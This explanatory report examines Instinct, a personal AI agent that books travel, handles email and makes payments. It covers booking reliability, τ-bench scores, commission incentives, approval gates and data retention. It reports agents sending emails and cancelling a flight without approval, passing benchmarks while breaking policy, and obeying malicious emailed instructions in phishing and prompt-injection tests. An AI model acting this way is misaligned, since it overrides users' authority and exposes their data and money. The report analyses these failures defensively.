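Suppose the user is in San Francisco. The flight takes about five and a half hours and New York is three hours ahead, so a 15:00 departure lands at about 23:30. If the message arrives at 17:00, no flight can get the user there tonight, and the agent must either say so or book an overnight flight that lands in the morning. The message also gives no return date, so the agent must either ask how many nights to book or guess.

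The order of the bookings matters too. An agent that pays for a non-refundable hotel room in New York before booking the user's seat there may leave the user with a room they can't get to.

### Software connections, websites and phone calls

A direct connection lets the agent's software exchange structured data with a travel company's software. The agent submits the airports, date and number of passengers, and gets back offers with prices and fare rules. Amadeus is connecting its systems, which many airlines and travel agencies use, to Anthropic's Claude, according to Skift (2026). Instinct hasn't said which direct connections it has.

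The typical failure on this route is a stale price. Search systems often store recent fares to answer quickly, and someone else can buy the last cheap seat before the agent books. An agent might find a fare of $320, compare hotels for ten minutes and return to a fare of $410. It should request the price again just before paying, but only the user can decide whether $410 is acceptable.

Computer use on a website fails if the business blocks automation. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the terms that apply to every ticket. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that the contract now bans unauthorised AI agents from making, changing or servicing a ticket, and that United may cancel reservations made that way. According to *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026), agents need written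 permission, but search engines may still index the airline's public pages. Instinct hasn't announced that it has permission.

United's ban also covers bookings through travel agencies and price-comparison sites, according to the airline's statement, which Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) reproduces. United cited the risk of unintended purchases and exposed login details. The analyst Henry Harteveldt suggested two commercial reasons, that airlines pay for flight searches and that United doesn't want another intermediary between itself and its customers. For the New York traveller, the worst outcome is a cancelled ticket after the agent has paid for the hotel.

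Other airlines have different policies. Cross reports that Southwest built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights before going to its website, while Delta offers its own assistant and has no partnership that lets outside agents book directly. An agent therefore has to check each airline's rules, and the user's preferred airline may refuse it.

Restaurants have their own reasons to block automation. Resy, a reservation service, reports that bookings by bots and brokers end in no-shows four times as often as those by the general population. Its software flags misuse and cancels reservations that break its rules, and the company deactivates offending accounts. Resy temporarily suspended one Instinct user's account after the agent repeatedly tried to get a table, according to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026).

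Instinct can phone businesses that don't take online bookings. Dotson describes a phone concierge that handles restaurant reservations, doctor's appointments, cancellations and billing problems. It is unclear whether software makes all of these calls, because Dotson calls the feature a "white-glove service" and compares it with a human-concierge feature that Meta is testing.

If software makes the call, it can mishear "fifteen" as "fifty", or Tuesday as Thursday. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. The models completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech and no background noise, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. A text model completed 85%. In one characteristic failure, the agent mishears a name and can't find the account, then puts the letters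 together wrongly when the customer spells the name out.

These figures probably understate what a good voice agent can do now, because the models tested date from December 2025 to February 2026. The agents in the test also answered calls, whereas Instinct places them. Calls to busy restaurants are still noisy, and a spoken agreement leaves no record unless someone writes it down. The agent should repeat the date, time and name before hanging up, and ask for a written confirmation.

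### One-time codes and payment

As in the subscription example, an agent with mailbox access can find the one-time code that a website emails and enter it without waiting for the user. According to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*, Instinct did this to finish a Resy reservation for a tester, Anita Kirkovska.

But a user who receives an unexpected code also learns that a login is in progress and can stop it by ignoring the code. When the agent reads the code itself, the user may not notice a mistaken booking until the receipt arrives. Requiring both a password and an emailed code is meant to create two separate checks, but an agent that has the password and reads the inbox can pass both. According to Captain Compliance, Instinct's terms also let the agent enter "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user.

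Users can let the agent read login codes from their email for restaurant bookings, but not for accounts where a mistake would be expensive. For example, they can often set an airline account full of miles to send codes to their phone, or use an authenticator app, instead of email. The agent then has to ask for the code, which causes a delay if the user is asleep or in a meeting.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can search for and book flights, but it has the user take over for sensitive steps such as payment, according to Travel Weekly's *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*. In Shinn's example, Instinct completes the purchase itself with a stored card. Many users provide one within weeks of joining. Having the user take over lets them check the price and dates before paying, but it also requires them to be available, which makes the agent much less useful when the flight leaves in two hours.

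A card with its own spending limit is a useful compromise, because the bank enforces the limit whatever the agent does. The limit needs to be somewhat higher than the expected price, since hotels often hold a deposit on top of the room price and a card that covers only the room may be declined at check-in.

It isn't settled who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. Direct Message News points out that the rules for disputing card charges assume a person committed the fraud, and that agency law assumes the agent is a person or a company. A user who handed over the card voluntarily may struggle to argue that the charge was unauthorised, and the merchant can fairly reply that it supplied what was ordered.

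### How small errors add up

The New York trip can easily take twenty steps, counting each search, form and confirmation. If every step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps are independent, all twenty succeed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%.

Checking and retrying help a great deal. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches a share *c* of the failures and retries those steps once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*. The table gives the chance of completing all twenty steps.

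| Failures the check catches | 98% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 82% |
| Half | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |
| All | 99.2% | 99.8% |

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a check that catches 90% of failures reduces the failed trips from 33 in 100 to about five. In roughly four of those five, the check misses an error, so the agent will report success. The user's own check is therefore still worthwhile, even when the agent seems very reliable.

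The arithmetic is optimistic because it treats failures as independent and retries as harmless. An agent that has the wrong date in memory will enter it on the flight, the hotel and the car, and its check may compare all three with the same wrong date. Repeating a search does little harm, but paying again after a page freezes can buy a second ticket, so the agent must first find out whether the original payment went through. Even repeated attempts to reserve can cause trouble, as they did for the user Resy suspended.

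Some actions can't be retried. Direct Message News reports that one user asked Instinct for a flight's cancellation terms, and the agent cancelled the flight before showing the costs. It would make sense for an agent to do most of its checking on the few steps that pay, cancel or send something, because mistakes elsewhere are usually easy to correct.

### τ-bench and repeated success

While at Sierra, Shinn helped create *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of this kind of reliability with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as moving a flight. The agent under test talks to the customer, follows a written policy and uses software tools to read and change a database. The benchmark then compares the final database with the one correct result and checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the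 task required.

In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so to pass, the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead.

The paper also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of its successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of all its attempts:

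pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has an average success rate of 75%. Its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. The more familiar pass@k measures the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, so it rises as *k* grows. It suits a programmer who can run several versions and keep the one that works, but not a traveller who needs a ticket bought on the first attempt.

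The best model in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on average. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. If it had had a 61.2% chance of solving every task on each attempt, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Ten successful restaurant bookings are therefore weak evidence that the agent can change a complicated flight.

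Yao and colleagues also examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures in retail. In 55% of them, the agent gave a tool the wrong details or told the customer something wrong. In another 25%, it made the wrong decision. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange two items and the shop allowed only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged the first item alone, which left the customer unable to exchange the second. In most of the remaining failures, the agent completed only part of a longer request. An agent booking travel could similarly buy a ticket for the wrong date, make a change that forfeits the fare, or book a flight without the hotel.

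Scores have since risen a long way. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, which collects published results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on retail in August 2026. On τ²-bench, a later version of the test, GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks at 80.0% on 20 November, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. OpenRouter, which sends developers' requests to different model providers, uses the test to compare providers rather than to find the most capable model, so the best models may well score higher. Researchers have also corrected some of the retail and airline tasks, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), so exact comparisons with 2024 scores are unreliable.

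Small models have improved as well. *Mingbird* (2026) reports 76.3% on retail tasks and 74.0% on airline tasks for an open model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The same model scored only 50.0% on the airline tasks when run with different software. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model itself, which is encouraging for a company without its own foundation model. But there are only 50 airline tasks, so the gap between 74% and 80% is just three tasks.

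Most of these 2026 figures are averages over single attempts, so they don't give the chance that an agent will succeed every time it repeats a task. Some researchers now report this consistency separately. *SEATauBench* divides the chance of repeated success by the average success rate, so a perfectly consistent agent scores 1. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of airline tasks lists consistency, predictability, robustness and safety alongside accuracy.

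τ²-bench also added telephone-support tasks in which the customer has tools of their own. Agents did 18 to 25 points worse when they had to guide the customer than when they acted alone, as *DuplexWorld* (2026) recounts. A booking that requires the user to approve a charge in a banking app has the same difficulty.

An agent can also score well while breaking the policy. For example, it may return an item without the customer's confirmation and still produce the correct database. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success" and audits the agent's actions separately from its statements.

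Instinct hasn't published a score on any of these tests. Even a good score would leave much unknown, because a τ-bench agent works for the airline and has reliable tools for changing its database, whereas Instinct works for the customer and often has to use a website designed for people. The τ-bench paper also calls self-reflection, the method of Shinn's own *Reflexion*, unrealistic for customer service because an agent gets only one chance to serve the user. Most bookings allow only one attempt too.

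### A billion dollars in transactions

Shinn said in September that Instinct's annual transaction volume had reached about $1 billion, half of it from travel. 虎嗅网 calls the figure annualised, which usually means it was extrapolated from a recent month or quarter. Instinct has just over 100,000 users, so this works out to roughly $10,000 per user per year. That is high for ordinary consumers but believable for early adopters in Silicon Valley who travel on business.

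Pulse 2.0's *Instinct Raises $250 Million At $2.5 Billion Valuation* reports that people have used Instinct for more than travel, including hiring home-service providers, shopping for insurance and ordering merchandise, and that Shinn said it helped one user buy a house. A few very large purchases could account for a noticeable share of the total, depending on what the company counts.

The volume shows that people trust the agent with a lot of money, but it doesn't measure how often the agent gets things right. A ticket for the wrong day still counts toward the total, and if the user then buys a replacement, the total may include both. Shinn didn't say whether the company subtracts refunds and cancellations.

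Transaction volume is also different from revenue, and Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026) notes that Instinct has disclosed no revenue figures. A 3% commission on $1 billion would bring in $30 million a year, and a 30% commission would bring in $300 million.

### Commission instead of advertising

Shinn refuses to sell advertising. According to 龙, the fear is that an agent cleverer than its user would use that intelligence to sell them things they don't want. Instead of advertisers funding Instinct, merchants would pay it a share of each sale and users would pay nothing, an arrangement Shinn compares to Apple Pay. Shinn cites rates of 2% to 3% at Shopify, about 10% at Amazon, and up to 30% at some boutique hotels. Instinct doesn't yet know what it will charge but aims for the high end.

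Magic, GoButler and Facebook M offered concierge services by text message about a decade ago, and Skift attributes their failure to cost.

The comparison with Apple Pay leaves out an important difference. A shopper has normally chosen the shop before paying with Apple Pay, so Apple's fee has little chance to affect the choice. Instinct often makes the choice, or at least the shortlist. Consider two hotels that both meet a user's request:

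| | Price per night | Commission rate | Instinct earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | $300 | 10% | $30.00 |
| Hotel B | $330 | 25% | $82.50 |

If the agent picks Hotel B, the user pays $30 more and Instinct earns $52.50 more. The incentive is much the same as with advertising, except that the merchant pays only if someone books.

The agent could come to favour Hotel B without anyone at the company intending it, if the team tested two versions and kept the one that earned more. Commission could also bias the agent towards buying, since cancelling a subscription presumably earns nothing. Merchants that pay no commission might appear less often, even when they are cheaper.

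Instinct also has a good reason not to bias its recommendations: a customer who stays for years is worth far more than an extra $52.50, and would leave if they felt cheated. But this restrains the company only if users notice, and someone who has asked the agent to compare hotels is unlikely to repeat the comparison themselves. Instinct therefore still has an incentive to bias its recommendations, though there is no public evidence that it does.

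The company could reduce the problem by withholding commission data from the model that ranks the options, or by charging every hotel the same percentage, though more expensive rooms would still earn it more. It could test for bias by randomly changing the commission data that the ranking software receives and checking whether the recommendations change. Outsiders would find bias harder to detect because they don't know the rates. Users can at least ask for the cheapest option that meets their request, including direct bookings, and occasionally compare the result with the hotel's own website.

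### Before delegating and afterwards

A good request settles the points on which a wrong guess would cost money. For the New York trip, these are mainly:

- **Price ceiling:** the most the agent may spend on the flight and on each hotel night, including taxes, fees and bags.
- **Dates and times:** the latest acceptable arrival, the return date and whether an overnight flight will do.
- **Refund terms:** whether the booking must be refundable, and until when. Restaurants can charge too: one man in Los Angeles reportedly paid a $200 cancellation fee for a table he hadn't authorised.
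- **Traveller's name:** the full name exactly as it appears on the identity document, which may differ from the name on the user's email account.

A user can put a trip's requirements and spending limits in one text, such as "San Francisco to New York, landing before midnight, back Thursday after 5 p.m., flights up to $700 in total, refundable hotel up to $350 a night with taxes, ask me if nothing fits." An instruction like this makes mistakes less likely, but only a check outside the model can block a purchase.

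After the agent books a flight, the user should look up the confirmation number on the airline's website, since the agent's text could repeat an error in the booking. The user can then compare the name, date, airport and total charged with the request. The date is easy to get wrong for a flight at 00:15 on Friday, because passengers need to be at the airport on Thursday night. The card statement will show any duplicate payment, and a call to the hotel can confirm a late arrival.

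It is best to do this straight away, because US rules generally let passengers cancel a flight for free within 24 hours of booking, or hold the fare for that long, but only if they book at least seven days before departure. Travellers should also check in themselves, because United warns that an agent can't make the required declaration about banned items in luggage on a traveller's behalf.

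## Preventing actions the user did not approve

An agent that can send, book and pay will sometimes do things its user never approved. It may misjudge what the user has authorised, or text from someone else, such as a stranger's email, may mislead it. Telling the agent in the conversation to ask first helps in both cases, but this is much weaker than a check in the software.

### Two emails sent too early

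Bhatia was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's PR representative when the agent sent the email. Bhatia was still deciding what to say and hadn't explicitly approved a final version. The email caused no harm, but Bhatia concluded that an agent should ask before it sends an email, shares personal information or does anything else that is hard to undo. Bhatia then told Instinct to always ask for permission.

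Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, had a similar experience in August 2026. In a post that Captain Compliance reproduces, Stanton wrote that Instinct "was a little naughty and sent an innocuous email on my behalf" without checking first. Stanton disconnected the email account and added that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero".

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. It hasn't published which ones. Bhatia signed up in September, so the reply to the PR representative probably went out after the changes. If so, the changes either didn't cover sending email or didn't always work.

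We can learn little about how often this happens from two harmless emails among more than 100,000 users. Organisations that track such cases also classify them differently. The incident database lists Stanton's email as an incident, while OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated entry, classes the August reports as a hazard because nobody had documented actual harm. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) reports the same problem at Meta, where employees told the company its agent had taken actions they hadn't requested.

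Instinct hasn't explained why either email went out. One likely cause in any text-message agent is that people draft and approve emails in the same thread, in ordinary words. "Yes, that's better" might refer to one sentence or authorise the whole email, and the model has to infer which. Because the user originally asked for a reply, the model can also treat an unsent draft as an unfinished task and send it without approval.

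### Why an instruction is weaker than a gate

Bhatia's rule is a standing instruction. It works only if the agent gets four things right every time:

1. The software has to include the instruction in the model's input. In a thread that runs for months, the original message is a long way back, so this may depend on a memory search.
2. The model has to recognise that the rule applies. Accepting a calendar invitation notifies the organiser, for example, but a model might not count that as sending an email.
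3. The model has to judge whether the user has already said yes.
4. The model has to give the rule more weight than whatever else is in its input, including a later text such as "just deal with my inbox today".

If the agent sends five emails a day and gets all of this right 99% of the time, it would still send about 18 unapproved emails a year. Making the instruction more emphatic may not help much. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) cites a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent ignored 11 warnings in capital letters about a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the program.

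With an approval gate, the model can only request that an email go out. The software stores the exact text and the recipient, shows both to the user, and sends the stored copy if the user agrees. This safeguard doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgment. In Bhatia's case, the model could have made its request just as early, but the software would have asked Bhatia before sending the email.

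eesel AI, which sells AI agents to businesses, offers both arrangements in one menu. An action set to "Auto" runs by itself unless the customer's instructions tell the agent to ask first. With "Needs approval", the agent prepares the action and a person has to approve it before anything happens. "Disabled" removes the action entirely. Bhatia's arrangement amounts to "Auto" with an instruction.

Several agents that compete with Instinct require the user's approval or supervision for some actions. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the guide to an agent called Work, describes an approval step for actions such as calendar events and changes to shared files. The user can approve the single action, allow that type of action for the rest of the session, or decline. Mistral also warns that pressing the stop button may not prevent an action that has already reached another company's system. Besides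 stopping for payments, ChatGPT agent requires the user to keep the browser tab open and watch while it works on sensitive sites, and pauses if they move to another tab, according to OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) describes an invitation-only agent that needs approval before certain actions and, much like Instinct, works in the cloud while the user's devices are off.

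Gates are harder to build for a text-message agent. If a gate relies on the model to decide whether a reply such as "sounds good" means the user has agreed, it is no more reliable than an instruction. In a more reliable design, the software itself would send the user the final draft and accept only one exact reply, such as "SEND". It would also cancel the approval if the model changed the draft afterwards. A button on a web page would work too, and Instinct already builds temporary pages for other purposes.

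The gate also has to cover every route the agent can act through. Instinct might be able to send an email through the Gmail connection, from its own address, or from a browser logged in to Gmail, and a gate on one of these does not block the others. Phone calls are especially hard to gate because there is no final draft to approve, so the user can only approve the call in advance, with limits on what the agent may agree to.

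### The gates Instinct has now

By the company's account, Instinct has at least one system that can work as an approval gate. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) summarises Shinn's description of two checks that run separately from the main model. One examines content from outside, and the other examines actions before they take effect. Together they can audit an instruction, block it or ask the user for a second confirmation.

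Instinct hasn't published which actions trigger the confirmation or whether users can change the list. It also hasn't said whether a fixed rule or another model makes the decision. A fixed rule such as "always confirm a payment" applies every time, while a model that decides which payments look unusual will miss some. Bhatia dealt with the problem by texting an instruction, which suggests there was no obvious setting to change.

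One firm limit that is public concerns bank accounts. In November, Instinct began connecting to US users' accounts through Plaid, a company that links financial accounts to other software. The connection is read-only, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026), so the agent can see transactions but can't move money through Plaid. It can still spend money with a stored card.

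Users therefore shouldn't assume that Instinct will ask before it sends, buys or cancels something. The company warns in its privacy notice about unintended messages and payments, and its terms make the user responsible for the consequences, as Zeeb points out.

Users can test this by asking the agent to email a second address of their own and seeing whether it waits for approval, but a few successes are weak evidence. If the agent did not ask for approval 5% of the time, it would still pass ten tests in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A user would need 59 passes in a row to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence. A published description of the approval gate would be far more useful than these tests.

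Until then, a precise instruction is better than a vague one. "Before you send any email, show me the final text and the address, and wait until I reply SEND" is easier for the model to follow than "always ask me", because it only has to check the reply for one word.

### How a stranger's email can mislead the agent

A language model receives its input as one stream of text. When an agent handles the email from Dana, the caterer in the earlier example, that stream contains the company's instructions, the user's request, some facts from memory and Dana's message. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to treat a stranger's words as information, not orders. This training makes the right behaviour more likely, but nothing inside the model strictly prevents words in an email from influencing what it does next.

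Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text in an email or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Conffab's conference talk *Why LLMs Fall for Stories* describes it as "a competing story" in the model's input. Willison (2026), who writes about AI security, agreed with a reader that an attack isn't a classic prompt injection unless the model follows malicious instructions. Some attacks exploit the computer around the model instead.

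An agent can't ignore every request in an email, because ordinary emails often contain them. Dana, the caterer, wants a guest count by Thursday, and the user wants the agent to help answer her. An impostor using Dana's name could send a similar request for every guest's home address. The agent has to work out who is asking and whether a caterer needs that information, and the email may not contain enough information to tell.

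The danger depends on what else the agent can do. Captain Compliance notes that the security organisation OWASP warns about systems that read untrusted content, hold private data and take consequential actions. Each of these makes the others worse:

- An agent with no private data has little to reveal, though someone could still trick it into sending a foolish email.
- If it never reads anything from outside, strangers have no way to reach it.
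- If it can't send, post or pay, a stranger may corrupt its summary of the inbox but can't get the contents out.

Instinct has all three, and it needs them to be useful. It can answer Dana only because it can read her email, look up the guest count and reply. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that once a model can read someone's mailbox and act, other people can exploit its mistakes. Constantin reports that the security firm Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had turned on a mode called "Act without asking", because the agent would then read the mail silently.

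### Phishing tests

Alex Cohen, a co-founder of Hello Patient, tested Instinct in August by emailing malicious instructions to his own inbox. The agent followed them and returned a summary of his open tasks, according to Zeeb. Cohen deleted his account.

The test is good evidence that outside text could direct the agent, which is the basic failure behind every prompt injection. But it was a single test on Cohen's own account, and a list of tasks is fairly mild. The test doesn't show that a stranger could have obtained a password or a payment. It is also unclear whether the two checks Shinn described in September were already running, and Instinct hasn't published any test of them.

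The security company Varonis ran a more systematic test in June 2026 on an email agent called Pinchy. Pinchy ran on OpenClaw, a free agent program that people install on their own computers. TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* reports that Varonis filled an account with invented company data, including login details, customer records and calendar invitations, and told the agent to monitor and process incoming email. Varonis tested two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each with two sets of instructions. One set covered ordinary productivity. The other was stricter and, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation*, included explicit rules about phishing and checking a sender's identity.

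Varonis sent the agent four kinds of deceptive email. When a fake colleague asked for access during a supposed emergency, the agent forwarded the login details. When another asked for customer records for a presentation, it sent them without verifying the request. It was more careful with a gift card email that led to a phishing page, especially under the stricter instructions. The fourth kind tried to get the agent to authorise a malicious app.

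The test covered only 16 combinations (four scenarios, two models and two sets of instructions), too few to measure how often such attacks succeed. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since then. The pattern is still informative. The agent did best against the email that looked most like spam, and gave away the most in response to messages that looked like normal work. Written safety rules are standing instructions, and the clearest benefit VPNCentral reports from them was in the easiest case. With an approval gate, a person would have had to decide whether to send a set of passwords to that address.

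### Comparing the defences

Four kinds of defence can prevent an unwanted action or limit its damage.

| Defence | If the agent misjudges its user | If someone else's text misleads it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scopes | Blocks anything outside the permission | Blocks the same actions, however convincing the text | The agent can't do tasks that need the missing permission |
| Approval gates | Stop the action if the user notices the mistake | Stop the action if the user notices the deception | Interruptions, and delays when the user is away |
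| Limits on recipients and spending | Allow mistakes, but only within the limits | Keep data from unknown recipients and cap the loss | The user has to maintain the limits and make exceptions |
| Separating untrusted content from decisions | Doesn't help | Keeps a stranger's wording away from the model that acts | More computing and worse handling of unusual emails |

Narrow scopes are the most dependable of these, because the outside service enforces them. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, recommends read-only access where the risk is high. According to KnowDepot's summary, OWASP and a group of government cyber agencies led by America's CISA advise giving an agent only the access it needs. But an agent that can't send email is of limited use to someone like Bhatia, who wanted help answering it.

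Limits on recipients keep the agent more useful. A user planning a wedding could let the agent write to the caterer, the florist and the venue without approval, but require approval for any new address. A similar rule would probably have stopped the fake colleagues in the Varonis test, unless they were writing from a real colleague's account. The rule wouldn't prevent a premature reply to an approved recipient.

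Spending limits work best when something outside the agent's software enforces them, as a bank does with a card limit. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how a business can also require approval for payments and transfers that an agent starts. The agent uses a specially labelled key, so Stripe can recognise its requests and hold them until a person approves them.

Separating untrusted content from decisions takes more work. In one design, a model with no tools reads Dana's email and fills in a short form with the sender, the question and the deadline. A second model, which can send email, receives the form but never the original message. A stranger can still get a false deadline into the form, but will find it much harder to give the second model instructions. However, an email may contain details the form has no field for. If Dana also mentions that the venue's kitchen is closing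 early, for example, the agent will reply without taking that into account.

A filter that looks for hostile emails is easier to add, and Instinct's check on incoming content may be one. Filters help, but attackers can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of hostile emails and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The model might still not act on that email, and if it does, a gate might stop the action, so it makes sense to use several defences together.

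### When people approve without reading

Approval gates depend on people reading the requests, and people stop reading when there are too many. In a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, which Digital Applied cites, Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about a website's security certificate. Firefox users clicked through about a third of the equivalent warnings, so the design of warnings matters as well as their number. Digital Applied also cites a 2020 review in which people's attention declined after two or three exposures.

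The best recent figures come from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week, the agent asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned approvals off from the start.

For every 1,000 actions, that means 158 requests, of which users approved about 153 and declined about five. If each request takes ten seconds, people spend about 26 minutes to stop five actions. That would be worth the time if one of the five was an email with confidential data, but not if all five were harmless. The approval rate doesn't prove that people approved requests without reading them, since most may have deserved approval. But someone who always clicks "yes" will usually be right, which is how people get into the habit of doing it. Giri and Raina's users were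 programmers at work, and people who answer an assistant's texts between meetings may well be less careful.

Kiro now has a second model review actions that the user's own rules don't cover. It approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. This reduces the number of requests to the user, but it again relies on a model's judgment. A separate reviewer is still safer than an instruction to the main model, because it checks one proposed action at a time and doesn't depend on recalling a rule from months ago. The reviewer can also make mistakes, and text that misleads the main model may mislead the reviewer too if both read it. A fixed rule is better for payments and other serious actions.

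### Which actions should need approval

Digital Applied argues that an agent should decide whether to ask or act based on whether the user can undo the action. KnowDepot adds a good test for actions that an attacker might cause: "if a hidden instruction triggered this, could I undo it?" The table lists six common actions, from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Should the agent ask first? |
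|---|---|---|
| Label an email | Yes, by removing the label | No |
| Write a draft | Yes, by deleting it | No |
| Add a private event to the calendar | Yes, though a wrong time may mislead the user until they notice | No, but it should tell the user |
| Buy a refundable fare | Mostly, if the user cancels before the deadline and can wait for the money | Yes, unless the price is within a limit the user has set |
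| Send an email | No, the user can only send a correction | Yes, except for routine messages to chosen recipients |
| Buy a non-refundable fare | No, once any free cancellation period ends | Always, with the name, date and total price |

Some actions are harder to undo than they look. Adding a label is harmless, but if the agent also archives the email, the user may miss it. Creating an event with guests can send invitations immediately, so the agent should treat it like sending an email. Mistral's agent asks before it creates any calendar event, which is sensible for a client meeting but probably excessive for a private reminder.

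The harm an action could do also matters, not just whether it can be undone. A one-line thank-you note can't be taken back but rarely does any harm, while a $6,000 fare can use up a card's limit for days even if it is refundable. Delay matters too. If the agent finds the last cheap seat at three in the morning and asks for approval, the seat may be gone before the user replies. The user can avoid this by approving a purchase up to a set price the evening before, provided the software enforces the limit.

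Sorting actions this way also reduces approval fatigue. Suppose an agent labels 30 emails in a day, writes eight drafts, adds two private events and sends six emails. If it asked about every action, the user would get 46 requests. Asking only about sent emails would cut that to six, or to two if four of them were routine messages to chosen recipients. A new user can start by approving every email and add exceptions gradually. The CISA-led guidance similarly recommends starting with low-risk tasks.

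Cancellations need the same care as non-refundable purchases, because someone else may book a cancelled seat before the user reads the agent's text.

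## What Instinct keeps and how to remove it

Disconnecting a mailbox does not delete what the agent has already copied from it, or the summaries and conclusions the agent drew from those copies. This applies to users like Katie Jacobs Stanton, who disconnected hers after the agent sent an email she had not approved.

### Why copies survive a disconnection

Revoking an access token affects only future requests to Google. Whatever the agent has already fetched is on other companies' computers, where Google can't delete it.

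Suppose Dana, the caterer, wrote in October that the deposit for 80 guests was $2,400. A typical agent stores and indexes the text of her email. It mentions the deposit in the next morning's summary, so the figure is now in the conversation history too. The model might also save a conclusion that isn't in any email, such as "the wedding budget is about $10,000". Deleting one of these records doesn't necessarily delete the others.

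Business software has the same problem. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, lets a company connect its SharePoint documents so that a model can search them. KBY Technologies' *Deleting a SharePoint Data Source From a Bedrock Knowledge Base* explains that removing the connection leaves the text in the searchable store if its deletion policy is set to "RETAIN". To remove the text as well, the administrator has to switch the policy to "DELETE" before removing the connection.

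Instinct hasn't published how it stores data, so most of this table is inferred from its privacy policy and how such agents usually work.

| What the agent has produced or copied | After disconnecting Google | After deleting imported data | After closing the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied emails and their search index | Stay | Should go | Should go |
| Summaries in the conversation | Stay | May stay | Unclear |
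| Facts in memory | Stay | May stay | Unclear |
| Emails it sent to other people | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| A model already trained on the user's texts | Stays | Stays | Probably stays |

### Vo's inbox summary and Yang's deletion request

Claire Vo, host of the podcast *How I AI*, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 a.m. one day in August 2026. Zeeb recounts that it sent her a summary of her inbox at 2 p.m. According to Captain Compliance, when Vo asked why, the agent answered that it stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

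The OECD entry describes the August reports differently, saying that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked". That would be much more serious, because it would mean revoking access doesn't work. Vo's account suggests that Instinct was using stored copies. She wrote that "Instinct keeps copies of these emails in my record for arbitrary searching". The newest email in the store dated from before she disconnected, according to Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, and live access would probably have added three hours of new mail.

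The agent's explanation would be weak evidence by itself, since a language model can invent a plausible account of its own software. The full messages in Vo's data export are much better evidence. But the only source for the "plain text" detail seems to be the agent's answer. The phrase probably means text that the software can read and search, and we can't tell from it whether the company encrypts the disks that store the text.

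The summary probably came from a background task that kept running after the disconnection and used the stored emails instead of the live mailbox. Without the summary, Vo might never have learned about the copies. Other users who disconnected and heard nothing more from the agent may also have had copies of their emails in storage.

Peter Yang asked Instinct to delete his Gmail records, and it wouldn't. Vo couldn't delete hers at first either. The company acknowledged the gap and added a setting for deleting external data.

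It is unclear whether the company had decided to refuse such requests or had just never built a deletion tool. If the agent has no such tool, refusing is better than falsely replying "Done". Using the control in the settings is safer than texting the agent a request, because the agent could confirm a deletion that never happened.

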